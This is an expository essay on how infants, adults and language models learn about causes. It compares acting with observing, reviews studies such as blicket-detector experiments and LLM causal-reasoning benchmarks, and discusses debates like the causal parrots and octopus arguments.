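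The evidence is better for a different skill, recognising what another person is reaching for. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in which the mittens helped, some of which included babies who only watched. In *Shifting goals*, a related study of babies learning about other people's plans, the watchers saw more well-planned actions than their active partners performed, but as a group they gained nothing. Acting can therefore teach a baby something that watching doesn't, at least about people's goals. The evidence on whether this is also true of causes comes largely from Rakison and Krogh's experiment, which had no group of watchers.

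People whose movement has been severely limited from birth could provide a stronger test. Therapists were already giving Velcro mittens to children with severe motor problems, such as cerebral palsy, in the 1980s, but they did so to help the children handle toys, not to study their causal understanding. Even a child who can barely move would differ from Dummett's tree, which can observe but not act, because a baby who cries and sees somebody come has made something happen.

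### Wanting to be in control

Babies take an interest in what they can control well before they can reach for objects. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey reported giving eight-week-olds a mobile that turned whenever they pressed their heads against a pillow. Over two weeks these babies pressed more and more. Babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did did not press more over time.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a measure for this kind of control, which they call empowerment. It is the most information, in bits, that a learner's actions can carry about what happens next. Suppose a learner sets the lamp on the earlier panel by coin toss. If the lamp drives the buzzer, the buzzer matches it 80% of the time, and the empowerment is

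1 + 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

If the buzzer drives the lamp, or a hidden fluctuation drives both, the coin has no effect on the buzzer, so the empowerment is zero. The log of the untouched panel contains no actions, so the learner can't use it to measure control.

Eunice Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues argued in 2025 that this measure could connect reinforcement learning with research on causal learning, and reported that both children and adults respond to how controllable things are when choosing what to do. The idea is attractive because a baby who merely enjoys being in control would collect the right kind of evidence about causes without having a concept of cause. But the baby couldn't learn about the moon and the tides this way, since nobody controls those.

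### Information, timing and choice

With adults, experimenters can ask more precisely why acting helps. Setting the lamp by hand might teach people more than reading the log because they get better data, can more easily see what happened first, or think more about a test they chose themselves.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2003) asked people to work out which of several imaginary aliens were reading each other's minds. People could do this to some extent by observing which aliens had the same thoughts, but they did much better when they could also intervene on an alien and see which others were affected. Any good statistician would also do better with interventions, because they can distinguish causal structures that observation can't.

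David Lagnado and Steven Sloman had people study a chain of three variables, either by observing data or by intervening to produce it. Those who intervened again did better, but Lagnado and Sloman traced much of this advantage to timing. A person who sets a variable knows that it changed first, so anything that changes afterwards is probably an effect. Someone watching an experimenter could use the same clue.

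Researchers use a yoked control to test whether choosing matters. They pair each watcher with someone who acts, and the watcher sees the tests that person chose and their results, in the same order. Both then have the same information, and they also have the same timing clues if the watcher sees the results at the same pace. If the person who acted still learns more, the advantage must come from acting or choosing.

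In 2006 David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir found that people learned causal structures better from interventions they had chosen and made themselves than from watching another learner's interventions or carrying out ones that somebody else had picked. The second comparison suggests that the benefit comes from deciding what to try rather than from physically doing it. Watching was less of a disadvantage when the order of the tests made the tester's reasoning easier to see.

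### Three hundred adults and a puzzling machine

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, studied the same question in 306 adults aged 22 to 35, using an online version of the blicket detector. Players saw four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Any single nexiom could switch on some machines (a disjunctive rule), while other machines needed all the nexioms together (a conjunctive rule). Adults in earlier experiments were poor at spotting conjunctive rules, and sometimes worse than preschoolers, but they had only watched a fixed set of demonstrations.

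A simplified version shows why the conjunctive rule is harder. Suppose a player knows that exactly two of the four objects are nexioms. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, so 12 possibilities. Samiei and colleagues measure the information gained from a test as log₂(possibilities before ÷ possibilities after). If the player tries one object and the machine comes on, three possibilities are left, a gain of 2 bits. If it stays off, nine are left, a gain of only 0.4 bits. Single objects never switch on a conjunctive machine with two nexioms, so a player who tries them one by one learns little each time. Trying two objects together leaves six possibilities whether or not the machine comes on, a gain of 1 bit.

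Players in the real experiment had more to work out, because nobody told them about the two rules until they had finished testing. Samiei and colleagues divided them into three groups of 102, with half of each group on each rule:

- Active explorers chose their own tests, saw the results and stopped when they liked.
- Passive observers each watched the tests and results of one active explorer.
- Passive proposers each thought up tests of their own, but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead.

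Everyone then said which objects were nexioms and which rule the machine followed. Here are the shares of correct answers under the conjunctive rule, where a player had to name exactly the right set of objects.

| Group | Right objects | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Passive observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Passive proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Everyone found the disjunctive rule easier, but the active explorers were still ahead.

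The comparison between explorers and observers is the cleanest, because both saw the same evidence. About 35 of the 51 explorers found the right objects, compared with about 23 of the 51 observers. This is a substantial advantage for acting, but boredom could explain some of it, since the observers were watching somebody else play an online game for money. Observers also couldn't choose when the tests ended. Explorers stopped when they had settled their own doubts, and the observers may have had different ones.

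Still, nearly half of the observers chose exactly the right objects, compared with the one in six expected from picking two of the four at random. So even if acting helps, these observers could learn without it.

The proposers' result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests doesn't help unless people see what their own tests do, but their description doesn't make clear whether proposers also saw which objects the other person had tested. If they didn't, the feedback was misleading, because a proposer who suggested objects 1 and 3 could see the machine come on when somebody else had tried 2 and 4, and would reasonably draw the wrong conclusion. If they did see the other person's objects, they had the same evidence as the observers, and having their own plans seems to have made it harder to learn from that evidence.

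Choosing their own tests did not guarantee that people found the right answer either. Under the conjunctive rule, explorers ran 9.6 tests on average, but the 34 who identified both the objects and the rule correctly averaged 11.2. The other 17 must therefore have averaged about six, so many of them probably stopped too soon.

### Six language models at the same machine

Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose tests on the same kind of machine, 24 times under each rule. The table shows how many times each model got both the objects and the rule right.

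| Player | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under both rules. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally fall short of the top human performers on the conjunctive rule, but they define top performers as people with a perfect score, so no model could beat them. When GPT-5 solved the conjunctive machine, it had used 10.4 tests on average, fewer than the 11.2 for people who solved it but more than the 8.5 for the top performers.

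The other models struggled with the conjunctive rule, as people do, and when they misidentified the objects, they were usually off by only one. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. It also can't show whether choosing tests helped the models, because they all chose their own and none had to learn by watching. The table does show that a system trained largely on text can run a small experiment and interpret it at least as well as most adults.

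### Toddlers who predict but do not act

Children can learn that one event follows another without realising that they could make the second happen themselves. *Just do it?* (Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, 2010) begins with a thought experiment by Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An ape sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground. Tomasello and Call wrote that most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch itself.

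Bonawitz, Woodward and colleagues built a version of this for toddlers. A block slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a second block, the base. A toy airplane, joined to the base by a bright orange wire, then lit up and spun. A hidden assistant controlled both the block and the plane. After four repetitions, the block touched the base but the plane did nothing. Of 18 toddlers, with an average age of two, 16 looked at the plane anyway, so they had learned to expect it to start.

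The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked them to make the toy go. None of the 16 toddlers moved the block to the base within a minute, whereas 10 of 16 preschoolers, aged about four, did. When the experimenter prompted the toddlers by sliding the block almost all the way, 14 of them completed the movement, but none looked up to see whether the plane would start.

In further experiments, Bonawitz and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They counted a toddler as succeeding if the child looked at the plane in anticipation after moving the block to the base.

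| What the toddlers saw or heard | Toddlers who succeeded |
|---|---|
| The block moves by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, but the plane always starts | 1 of 14 |
| The experimenter's hand moves the block | 13 of 16 |
| The block moves by itself, then a hand moves it once and the plane doesn't start | 9 of 16 |
| The block moves by itself, and the plane is fixed directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| The block moves by itself, and the experimenter says it can "make it go" | 8 of 16 |
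| The same words, but the experimenter asks the child to "turn on the toy" | 10 of 16 |
| The block moves by itself, and the experimenter only draws attention to it | 1 of 16 |

The groups are small, and Bonawitz and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on comparisons between separate experiments. But the jump from none to most is unlikely to be chance. It also rules out some mundane explanations, such as toddlers not wanting the plane to spin or being afraid of a block that moves by itself.

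In the last row, talking about the block without causal words got more toddlers to move it to the base without prompting, 6 of 16, but only one of them then looked at the plane. They had become more interested in the block but had not come to expect that moving it would have an effect.

A toddler's caution is defensible, since something hidden could have been moving the block and starting the plane, as was in fact the case. But a child who suspected this could have tested it by moving the block. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that very young children may keep what they know from watching separate from what they know about actions, and only gradually join the two. If so, a two-year-old in this experiment would be rather like a network trained on the log of the panel, able to predict what comes next but not what would happen if somebody forced the lamp on.

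The difficulty seems to go beyond getting toddlers to act. In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) hid the end of the block's path behind a screen and measured only where toddlers looked. Toddlers were sensitive to whether the block had touched the base when they could suppose that someone had set it moving, or when the experimenter used causal words, but not when the block simply moved by itself.

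Rats may manage part of what these toddlers could not. Bonawitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues in which rats learned that a light went with a tone and also with food. The rats expected food when the tone sounded on its own, but not when they set it off themselves by pressing a lever. This is correct if the light causes both the tone and the food, and it amounts to treating P(food | tone) differently from P(food | do(tone)). Other researchers dispute this interpretation. When Bonawitz and colleagues wrote, they also knew of no study in which an animal had invented a suitable new intervention after only observing that one event predicted another.

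### Watching somebody do it

Seeing a hand on the block helped the toddlers most. In 2012 Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Gopnik showed two- to four-year-olds two identical objects, one of which set off an effect some distance away when somebody used it. The children chose the right object themselves and looked towards where the effect would appear. When the effect came before its supposed cause, their choices fell to chance. The youngest again did better when a person had produced the events than when the same events happened on their own.

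Waismeyer and Meltzoff (2017), in *Learning to make things happen*, also tested infants on physical and social events, and treat this kind of observation as a central way of learning from people. For some skills, watching may even work better than practice. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* reports experiments on babies learning to pull in a toy with a rake, a tool whose use isn't obvious to a child under two. The results suggest that babies may learn more about what the rake is for by watching than by handling it.

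Watching a person is passive learning, but it is very different from reading a record of events in which nobody intervened, because a deliberate movement is usually an intervention. Woodward suggested that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default, and toddlers seem to treat other people's actions the same way. This assumption is right far more often than it is wrong, but it can mislead. Bonawitz and colleagues retell Cheng's childhood memory of dropping a vase just before a power cut hit the whole city and worrying that she had caused it.

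Toddlers can also combine what they see a person do with what they have seen happen on its own. Meltzoff and Blumenthal showed two-year-olds that when a machine made a sound, an object several feet away lit up. They then hid the object while an adult made the sound by poking a stick into the machine. Once the object was back in view, the children poked the machine themselves and looked at the object, expecting it to light up, even though they had never seen anyone's action light it.

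Infants can sometimes learn a cause by watching even when no person is acting. In an experiment by Thompson and Russell, 14-month-olds watched a cloth that seemed to move by itself and carry a toy with it, and then pushed the cloth to move the toy. The cloth and the toy were touching, as the plane and the base were in the version that toddlers could solve. So people in these studies can learn from more than their own experiments, but they seem to start with strong preferences about what counts as a likely cause, such as people's actions and direct contact. Pearl and Bengio were arguing about built-in assumptions of this kind.

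### Taking an adult's word for it

The effect of causal words on toddlers resembles training on labels. The experimenter's remark that the block could make the toy go was a causal label for a few otherwise unchanged demonstrations. With the remark, at least half of the toddlers expected their own action to work, compared with none without it.

Bonawitz and colleagues offer two explanations. Hearing the same words for what the block does and what the child should do may help the child connect the two, or the child may simply take the words as testimony that one thing causes the other. Toddlers did at least as well when the request used different words from the description, so matching words can't fully explain the result.

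The words worked because these two-year-olds already understood "make it go". They had presumably heard it many times while someone, often the children themselves, made something go. A classifier that outputs +1 has no such history. So the result supports Anscombe's view that children learn causal words early and put them to use, but it doesn't show that a child could get the idea of a cause from words alone.

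Children don't accept everything they hear. Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues (2012), in *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes*, give the example of a child watching an adult try blocks on a blicket detector. If the adult's block doesn't activate the detector, the child may decide that the adult doesn't know what she's doing. If the adult says she knows how the detector works, the child may conclude that she is teaching and copy her choice. The child is learning about both the detector and the adult, and uses what they know about each to judge the other.

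Experimenting is a practical way for a child to learn a cause only when the cause and its effect are easy to see. A four-year-old can't see a germ, and can't learn much by skipping a hand-wash, because usually no illness follows, and when one does, it starts days later and could have come from anywhere. To find the effect by experiment, the child would need to decide by coin toss each day whether to wash, and keep records for a very long time. Instead, an adult says that germs make people ill and that soap removes them, and the child has a correct causal belief the same day. The child can check only the adult's reliability, by remembering how often that person has been right about things children can see for themselves, such as blocks and hot stoves.

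## Can text written by people who act replace acting?

A child who hears that germs make people ill benefits from experiments she never ran. A language model trained only on text learns everything secondhand. Its learning is passive, but many of the people who wrote the text had intervened in the world or had read about someone who did. Text can therefore contain the results of interventions, which a log of a system nobody touched cannot.

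### What a trial report adds to a table

Suppose a hospital's records show that 100 of the 1,000 patients who took a drug died, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who didn't. These numbers would look the same whether the drug saved lives or doctors gave it mainly to healthier patients.

Someone might describe the same numbers by writing that the trial halved the death rate. The reader learns from the word "trial" that researchers decided who got the drug, probably by lot, just as the reader of the engineer's notebook learns from one column which entries were forced. "Halved" is a causal verb of the kind Anscombe had in mind, and a writer who uses it claims that P(death | do(drug)) is half of P(death | do(no drug)). A careful writer who had only the hospital's records would have written that patients who took the drug died half as often.

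Training a model to predict words rewards it for distinguishing these two sentences, because different text tends to follow each. The paragraph after the first may describe doctors starting to prescribe the drug, while the paragraph after the second is more likely to explain that the patients who took the drug were younger.

In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) think a language model gets expectations about what affects what from its training text, much as human scientists get many of theirs from reading before they plan an experiment. Given variables with names like "unemployment rate", the model tends to propose plausible interventions before anyone has trained it for the task.

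In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) argues that models can learn more from text than the conclusions people wrote down, because a model is trained on the same words in an enormous range of contexts and learns which changes make a difference to what follows. He considers this fundamentally similar to experimenting, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time. The similarity is limited, though, because nobody chose the contexts at random. The model primarily learns what makes a difference to what people *write*, which matches what makes a difference in the world only to the extent that the writers were right about it.

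### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case against learning causes from text. By the causal hierarchy theorem, nobody can get causal answers from purely observational data without causal assumptions. The paper starts from the puzzle that language models often answer causal questions correctly, even though they never measure or change anything.

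Their solution is that the data can contain the assumptions. For example, altitude affects temperature, and the data about this could be a table of measurements from weather stations or a Wikipedia article explaining that it gets colder as you go up. A learner with the table has to work out the direction of causation, but a learner with the article can repeat what it says.

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, three fair coins are flipped for each country. The country is rich if the first lands heads. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and the second lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and the third lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Forcing a country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave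 its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

A reader who has only the table cannot tell whether the answer is a half or a quarter. If the reader also finds a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none between chocolate and laureates, they can look up the overall share of countries with many laureates and answer "a quarter" without doing an experiment. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. Whatever process leads people to draw and publish such diagrams is meta in this sense.

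The rest of the argument is about how a language model would use such facts:

1. People write down causal facts, and they also write questions about those facts, with answers.
2. The statements and the answers go together in text, because both reflect the same world. Zečević and colleagues call this a correlation of causal facts.
3. Training rewards a model for learning this correlation, as it does for any other.
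4. The model can therefore answer a causal question correctly by reciting, without inferring a cause from anything.

They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting a causal fact from its training text. They say that proving this would require identifying the process behind the causal facts in the text, showing that reciting those facts is the best strategy for reducing the training error, and showing that models do recite them. They consider the first two steps infeasible and test only the third. The models often failed to recite facts that they had probably read, so they call the models weak parrots.

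The argument explains well how a model *could* answer correctly without working anything out. The conjecture goes much further, and one of the paper's own experiments counts against it. The researchers asked six questions about chains of causes between things with invented names, such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of them right, but GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have read that one of these things causes another. The questions stated each link, so it only had to combine them, but that still takes more than reciting text.

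The paper also gives the hierarchy theorem as one argument that language models cannot be causal, which seems inconsistent with its own solution to the puzzle. The theorem limits what someone can learn about patients by observing patients. Someone who reads a trial report is observing text, but the writer of that text already had an answer from the second layer, the layer of doing.

### Right answers from the names alone

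In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The models did better at this than any earlier method, according to *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026), and the result made many people more optimistic.

The test included the cause-effect pairs that Mooij and colleagues had collected. The language models were given only the names of the variables, whereas the additive-noise method had used only the numerical data. The models' task was therefore different, and closer to that of a person who knows that mountains are cold but has never looked at weather-station data.

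Zečević and colleagues replied that the result fitted their own theory, and that Kıcıman and colleagues had accepted correlations of causal facts as a reasonable explanation. They also doubted some of the labels. One example pairs the protein content of a cow's milk with the week in which somebody measured it, and it isn't obvious what a right answer would show. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) reached a similar verdict in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They thought that models could already answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

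### Graphs that a model has seen before

A model may do well on a published test because it has read the answers. Amit Sharma, who worked with Kıcıman on the 2023 results, later helped to check for this. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 only the names and variables of well-known causal graphs and asked it for the arrows. It got every arrow right for three small graphs, including Asia, an old teaching example about lung disease, but did much worse on larger graphs.

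They then collected four graphs that experts had drawn too recently for the models in their main tests to have been trained on them. One has 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, such as age and brain volume. A popular method for getting causal graphs from a language model had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 on Asia, but only 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

Memory probably explains much of that gap, but the new graph was also harder because the five experts who contributed to it disagreed substantially. The final version kept any arrow that at least two of them accepted. Even so, the language model scored 0.54 without any data, close to the 0.55 that the best purely statistical method achieved with simulated data from the same graph. The model's training text presumably described many of the individual relationships. Combining the model's graph with an analysis of the data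 raised the score to 0.67.

A language model can remember at least two kinds of things, test answers that are useless for anything else and causal knowledge that a scientist can use, such as the fact that the brain shrinks with age. Some studies have tried to rule out only the first kind. *DMCD* (2026) replaced variable names with neutral ones like X₁ and reworded the descriptions, and found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its good results. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) also disguised the names, which made many of the graphs harder to recognise, but the language model didn't help more with the graphs that were easier to recognise. This evidence is weak, because another language model judged how recognisable each graph was.

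### Variables that mean nothing

Invented variables can rule out both kinds of remembering. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models a story in which two independent causes share one effect, a structure called a collider. One version used variable names like "u8jzPde0Ig". The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 48 students who had earlier judged the same causal structure in stories about the economy, the weather and society.

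Most models used the structure correctly. When an effect has occurred, finding one cause should make the other less likely, as with the flat battery and the broken starter motor. The students lowered their estimate of the other cause's probability by only about 10 percentage points, and most models lowered theirs by much more. When the students knew nothing about the effect, they also tended to think that one cause made the other more likely, although the story called the causes independent. Most models avoided this mistake.

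The students may have been reasonable, because they seemed to allow for causes that the story didn't mention, as a real mechanic would. The researchers warn that the models' stricter approach could fail when there may be such unmentioned causes. Still, a model that handles "u8jzPde0Ig" correctly isn't relying on anything it has read about that string.

Models look less capable on harder tests. Fine-tuned models did far worse on Corr2Cause when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables. *METER* (2026) reports that when models answer questions about a passage, they often ignore the causal information in it.

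In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLadder, a program that generates causal questions containing probabilities. GPT-5.5 answered about 95% of them correctly, but a simple classifier got 87% after training on superficial features, such as whether the first probability in the question was larger than the second. Removing the causal graph and the background information from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most about four percentage points. The researchers infer that the models had probably learned patterns in the program's questions from copies of CLadder in their training text.

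That may be right, but the small drop doesn't establish it. If 30% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did, and you have to answer yes or no to whether the treatment helps, "yes" is the sensible guess with or without a graph. The test shows that most CLadder questions don't require a graph, so a high score on them is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also tried the models on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, and every leading model scored about 50%, which is chance. It's a little odd that the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, got 79%. The models didn't pick up whatever clue the classifier was using, and they evidently didn't work out the answers either.

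### An octopus on the telegraph line

Some critics think that a model trained on text cannot understand the word "cause", or any other word. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made this case with a story. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The other islander doesn't notice until a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer.

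Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The octopus receives only the form of language, that is, the signals and their order.
2. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language.
3. The form alone doesn't reveal that relation.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean, however many it intercepts.
5. Sooner or later, an unfamiliar request will expose its ignorance.

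The first four steps concern meaning in general and apply to "coconut" as much as to "cause". Only the fifth involves causation, because advice about the sticks depends on what would happen if somebody hit the bear with them. An octopus that had never seen a bear might still have learned from the messages that hitting one makes it angry, while an octopus that had watched bears for years might know what the word "bear" refers to but not what hitting one with a stick would do.

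One can therefore accept the conclusion about meaning and still credit the octopus with causal knowledge. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, by Bender and Koller's definition, a system that had built a rich internal model of the world from language alone could use it to interpret sentences without any meaning being involved. The definition does not settle whether that model is right about what happens when somebody forces the lamp on.

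Most replies target the second and third steps. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) denies that what a word refers to determines its meaning. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although it refers to nothing. On this view, much of a word's meaning comes from how the concept relates to other concepts, and text contains many such relations. The reply seems especially strong for the word "cause". Hume could find no observable connection between two colliding billiard balls for the word to refer to, so an octopus that cannot see the balls may lack little that it needs to understand the word.

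A second reply is that words do need a connection to things, but a model can inherit one. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) draws on the view that a word refers to something because of the history of its use, whatever the speaker has experienced. Somebody who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because the word came from people who could tell them apart, and the words in a training text have the same history.

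*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most convincing if a mind can represent the world only through causal or informational links. A mind might also represent the world by having an internal structure that matches it, as a map matches a city. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence that text can produce such a match. Given a few matched pairs of words and images, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words can be lined up with those that vision models use for images, and the match extends to new pairs. An octopus that had seen a few labelled objects might then be able to name many more. But this evidence is about what things are like, and knowing how similar lamps and buzzers are doesn't tell you whether one affects the other.

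*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) concedes that an octopus trained only on text could not recognise a real bear, but argues that learning from language is learning about the world, because people use language to record what they know about it. This seems right for causal knowledge. The islander who has only sticks to fight off a bear needs to know what a bear does when somebody hits it, and people have written that down. If the octopus can't help her, a likely reason is that it learned from a conversation between two castaways and not from the much wider range of text people have written.

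### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

Alison Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and colleagues have argued that language models are like earlier cultural technologies such as writing and print, which pass on what people have already found out. Children imitate too, but they also explore the world and find out things that nobody told them. On this view, a model transmits human knowledge about causes but doesn't discover any.

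A counterexample would have to be a causal fact that nobody had written down. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides such facts through simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. In each, something has reduced output, and a language model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. It can set any of about 25 controls and see what happens to a fresh batch of 400 units. The names and units of measurement are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help the model find what is wrong with the simulated one.

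The researchers accept an answer only if the repair achieves at least 90% of the best repair's improvement and the model gives a mostly correct account of the causes. If the best repair would raise output by 20 units, the model's has to raise it by at least 18. GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The table shows how often the repair met the 90% threshold, regardless of the model's account of the causes.

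| What makes the system difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is hidden, and only one control reaches it | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The right control has to move the opposite way from what the correlation suggests | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
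| A treatment helps one group of units and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the most informative because a model that relied on the correlation would turn the control the wrong way, and it could not have learned the right way from any text. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in more than half of those systems. Together with GPT-5's success on the nexiom machines, this is good evidence that the claim about discovery is too strong for current models.

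The evidence has limits. The models still failed to repair most systems, and almost always failed when there were two separate causes. Every system came from one of nine templates and had a menu of controls and a clear goal, whereas a scientist usually has to decide what to measure and what would count as a repair. Models that answered causal questions well also didn't always investigate well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models when Chen and colleagues told it exactly what to find out, but it almost never repaired a system.

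Part of Gopnik's view also holds. The models may have learned from text how to use experiments, but they made these discoveries by experimenting, and there is no sign that they could have made them by reading.

### Knowing that smoking causes cancer

Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer heard it from a teacher or read it on a cigarette packet, and have never seen the evidence. Even the scientists who established it couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. They relied on records of people who had chosen whether to smoke, on other kinds of evidence, and on colleagues' measurements, which they took on trust.

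Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from physical measurements, and that someone who only reads the article lacks it. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that smoking causes cancer. That may be true in a demanding sense of "understand", but then the criticism applies to most people as much as to language models. Relying on other people's experiments doesn't count against a person or a model when the question is whether they *know the fact*.

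The person does have two advantages over the model. One is a lifetime of making things happen, so she can connect the word "causes" with switches she has flipped and cups she has dropped. If Reid was right, she has a concept that the model lacks. If Anscombe was right, she may have got it from language, much as the model did. Either way, she and the model can both work out that quitting smoking lowers the risk and that scrubbing the nicotine stains off a smoker's fingers doesn't.

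Her other advantage is that she can check some of what people tell her. She has compared their words with the world thousands of times and knows roughly whom to trust. A model that has only text can compare words only with other words. That comparison can still be informative if the writers reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of three writers is right 80% of the time. If they investigated independently and all agree that it's true, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. The same sentence appears three times in both cases, so training a model to predict it raises its probability by the same amount, unless something else in the text shows who copied whom.

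People make this mistake too, as when a rumour seems well supported because everybody repeats it. But a person who doubts that the lamp sets off the buzzer can test it by flipping the switch.

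## Can a learner trained on other people's experiments learn to run its own?

A language model can also flip switches if someone connects it to them. But choosing useful ones takes skill at finding things out, which it could lack even after reading many causal facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked whether a learner could acquire this skill passively. They compared this to reading about past experiments in a textbook and then successfully running new ones.

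### Experiment first, then pursue the goal

Their argument that this is possible in principle starts with a pile of recordings. In each recording, an expert faces a new system of variables with its own causal graph and does two things:

1. The expert sets every variable in turn and sees what happens to the others.
2. The expert uses the results to pursue a goal, such as making one of the variables as large as possible.

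The learner trains by imitation, which is supervised learning with the situation so far as the input and the expert's next action as the label. The first step, testing each variable once, is easy to imitate because the list of actions is the same whatever the causal graph. Following that list on an unfamiliar system gives the learner the results it needs to work out the causes, as long as the system is simple enough for one test per variable to reveal them. The learner must also learn to use those results to choose the best action, but the recordings contain many examples of this.

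All this depends on the learner being able to act after training. Suppose it has trained on recordings of engineers investigating panels. If it then gets a new panel and a battery, it can force first the lamp and then the buzzer, and work out the wiring. It can't do so from only a log of the new panel, and neither could anyone else. In a follow-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their trained learner had to intervene on new systems rather than just observe them.

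In the main experiment, each system had five variables, A to E, with a new computer-generated graph for each recording. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network on graphs in which E depended most strongly on D, or on something that D acted through, and asked it to make E as large as possible. The network earned close to the highest possible reward, whereas one that had only memorised what usually affects E would have ignored D.

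The network might have earned some of that reward with a simpler trick, such as repeating whichever test had produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. The researchers compared the network's choices with several such tricks and found that the choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than any of the tricks.

The network could also adapt its experiments to a cue. In a version with ten variables, the cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. When the cue marked a combination that had never come up in training, the network soon learned to test each marked variable once and none of the others.

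This is hard to reconcile with the idea that passively trained models are causal parrots, since no recording contained the fact that D affects E. However, the systems were tiny, and the network chose its experiments from a short list.

Imitation doesn't always work this well. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Kosoy and colleagues found in 2022 that learners trained by imitation on a blicket task could handle the causal structures they had trained on but not ones held out of training. Learners trained by reinforcement failed in the same way, so acting during training didn't guarantee that they could handle new structures either.

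### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a harder game, in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature matters. The player first gets three trials with a magic wand that can change an object's features. For example, the player can turn one object into the only square and pick it up. If that earns a reward, shape is the feature that matters. In the final trial, the player has no wand and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature.

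Networks also learned this game from recordings and applied what they learned to new combinations of features. They learned it much more readily when they also had to predict short explanations of the results, such as a remark that the hidden feature was shape.

Explanations made an even bigger difference when the training data were perfectly confounded. In these recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the networks couldn't tell from the recordings alone which feature mattered. The researchers then tested the networks on objects that were each unique in only one way. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unique texture.

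Like causal labels, the explanations settled a question that the data left open. But the networks followed whichever explanation they were given, so they would presumably have followed a mistaken one too.

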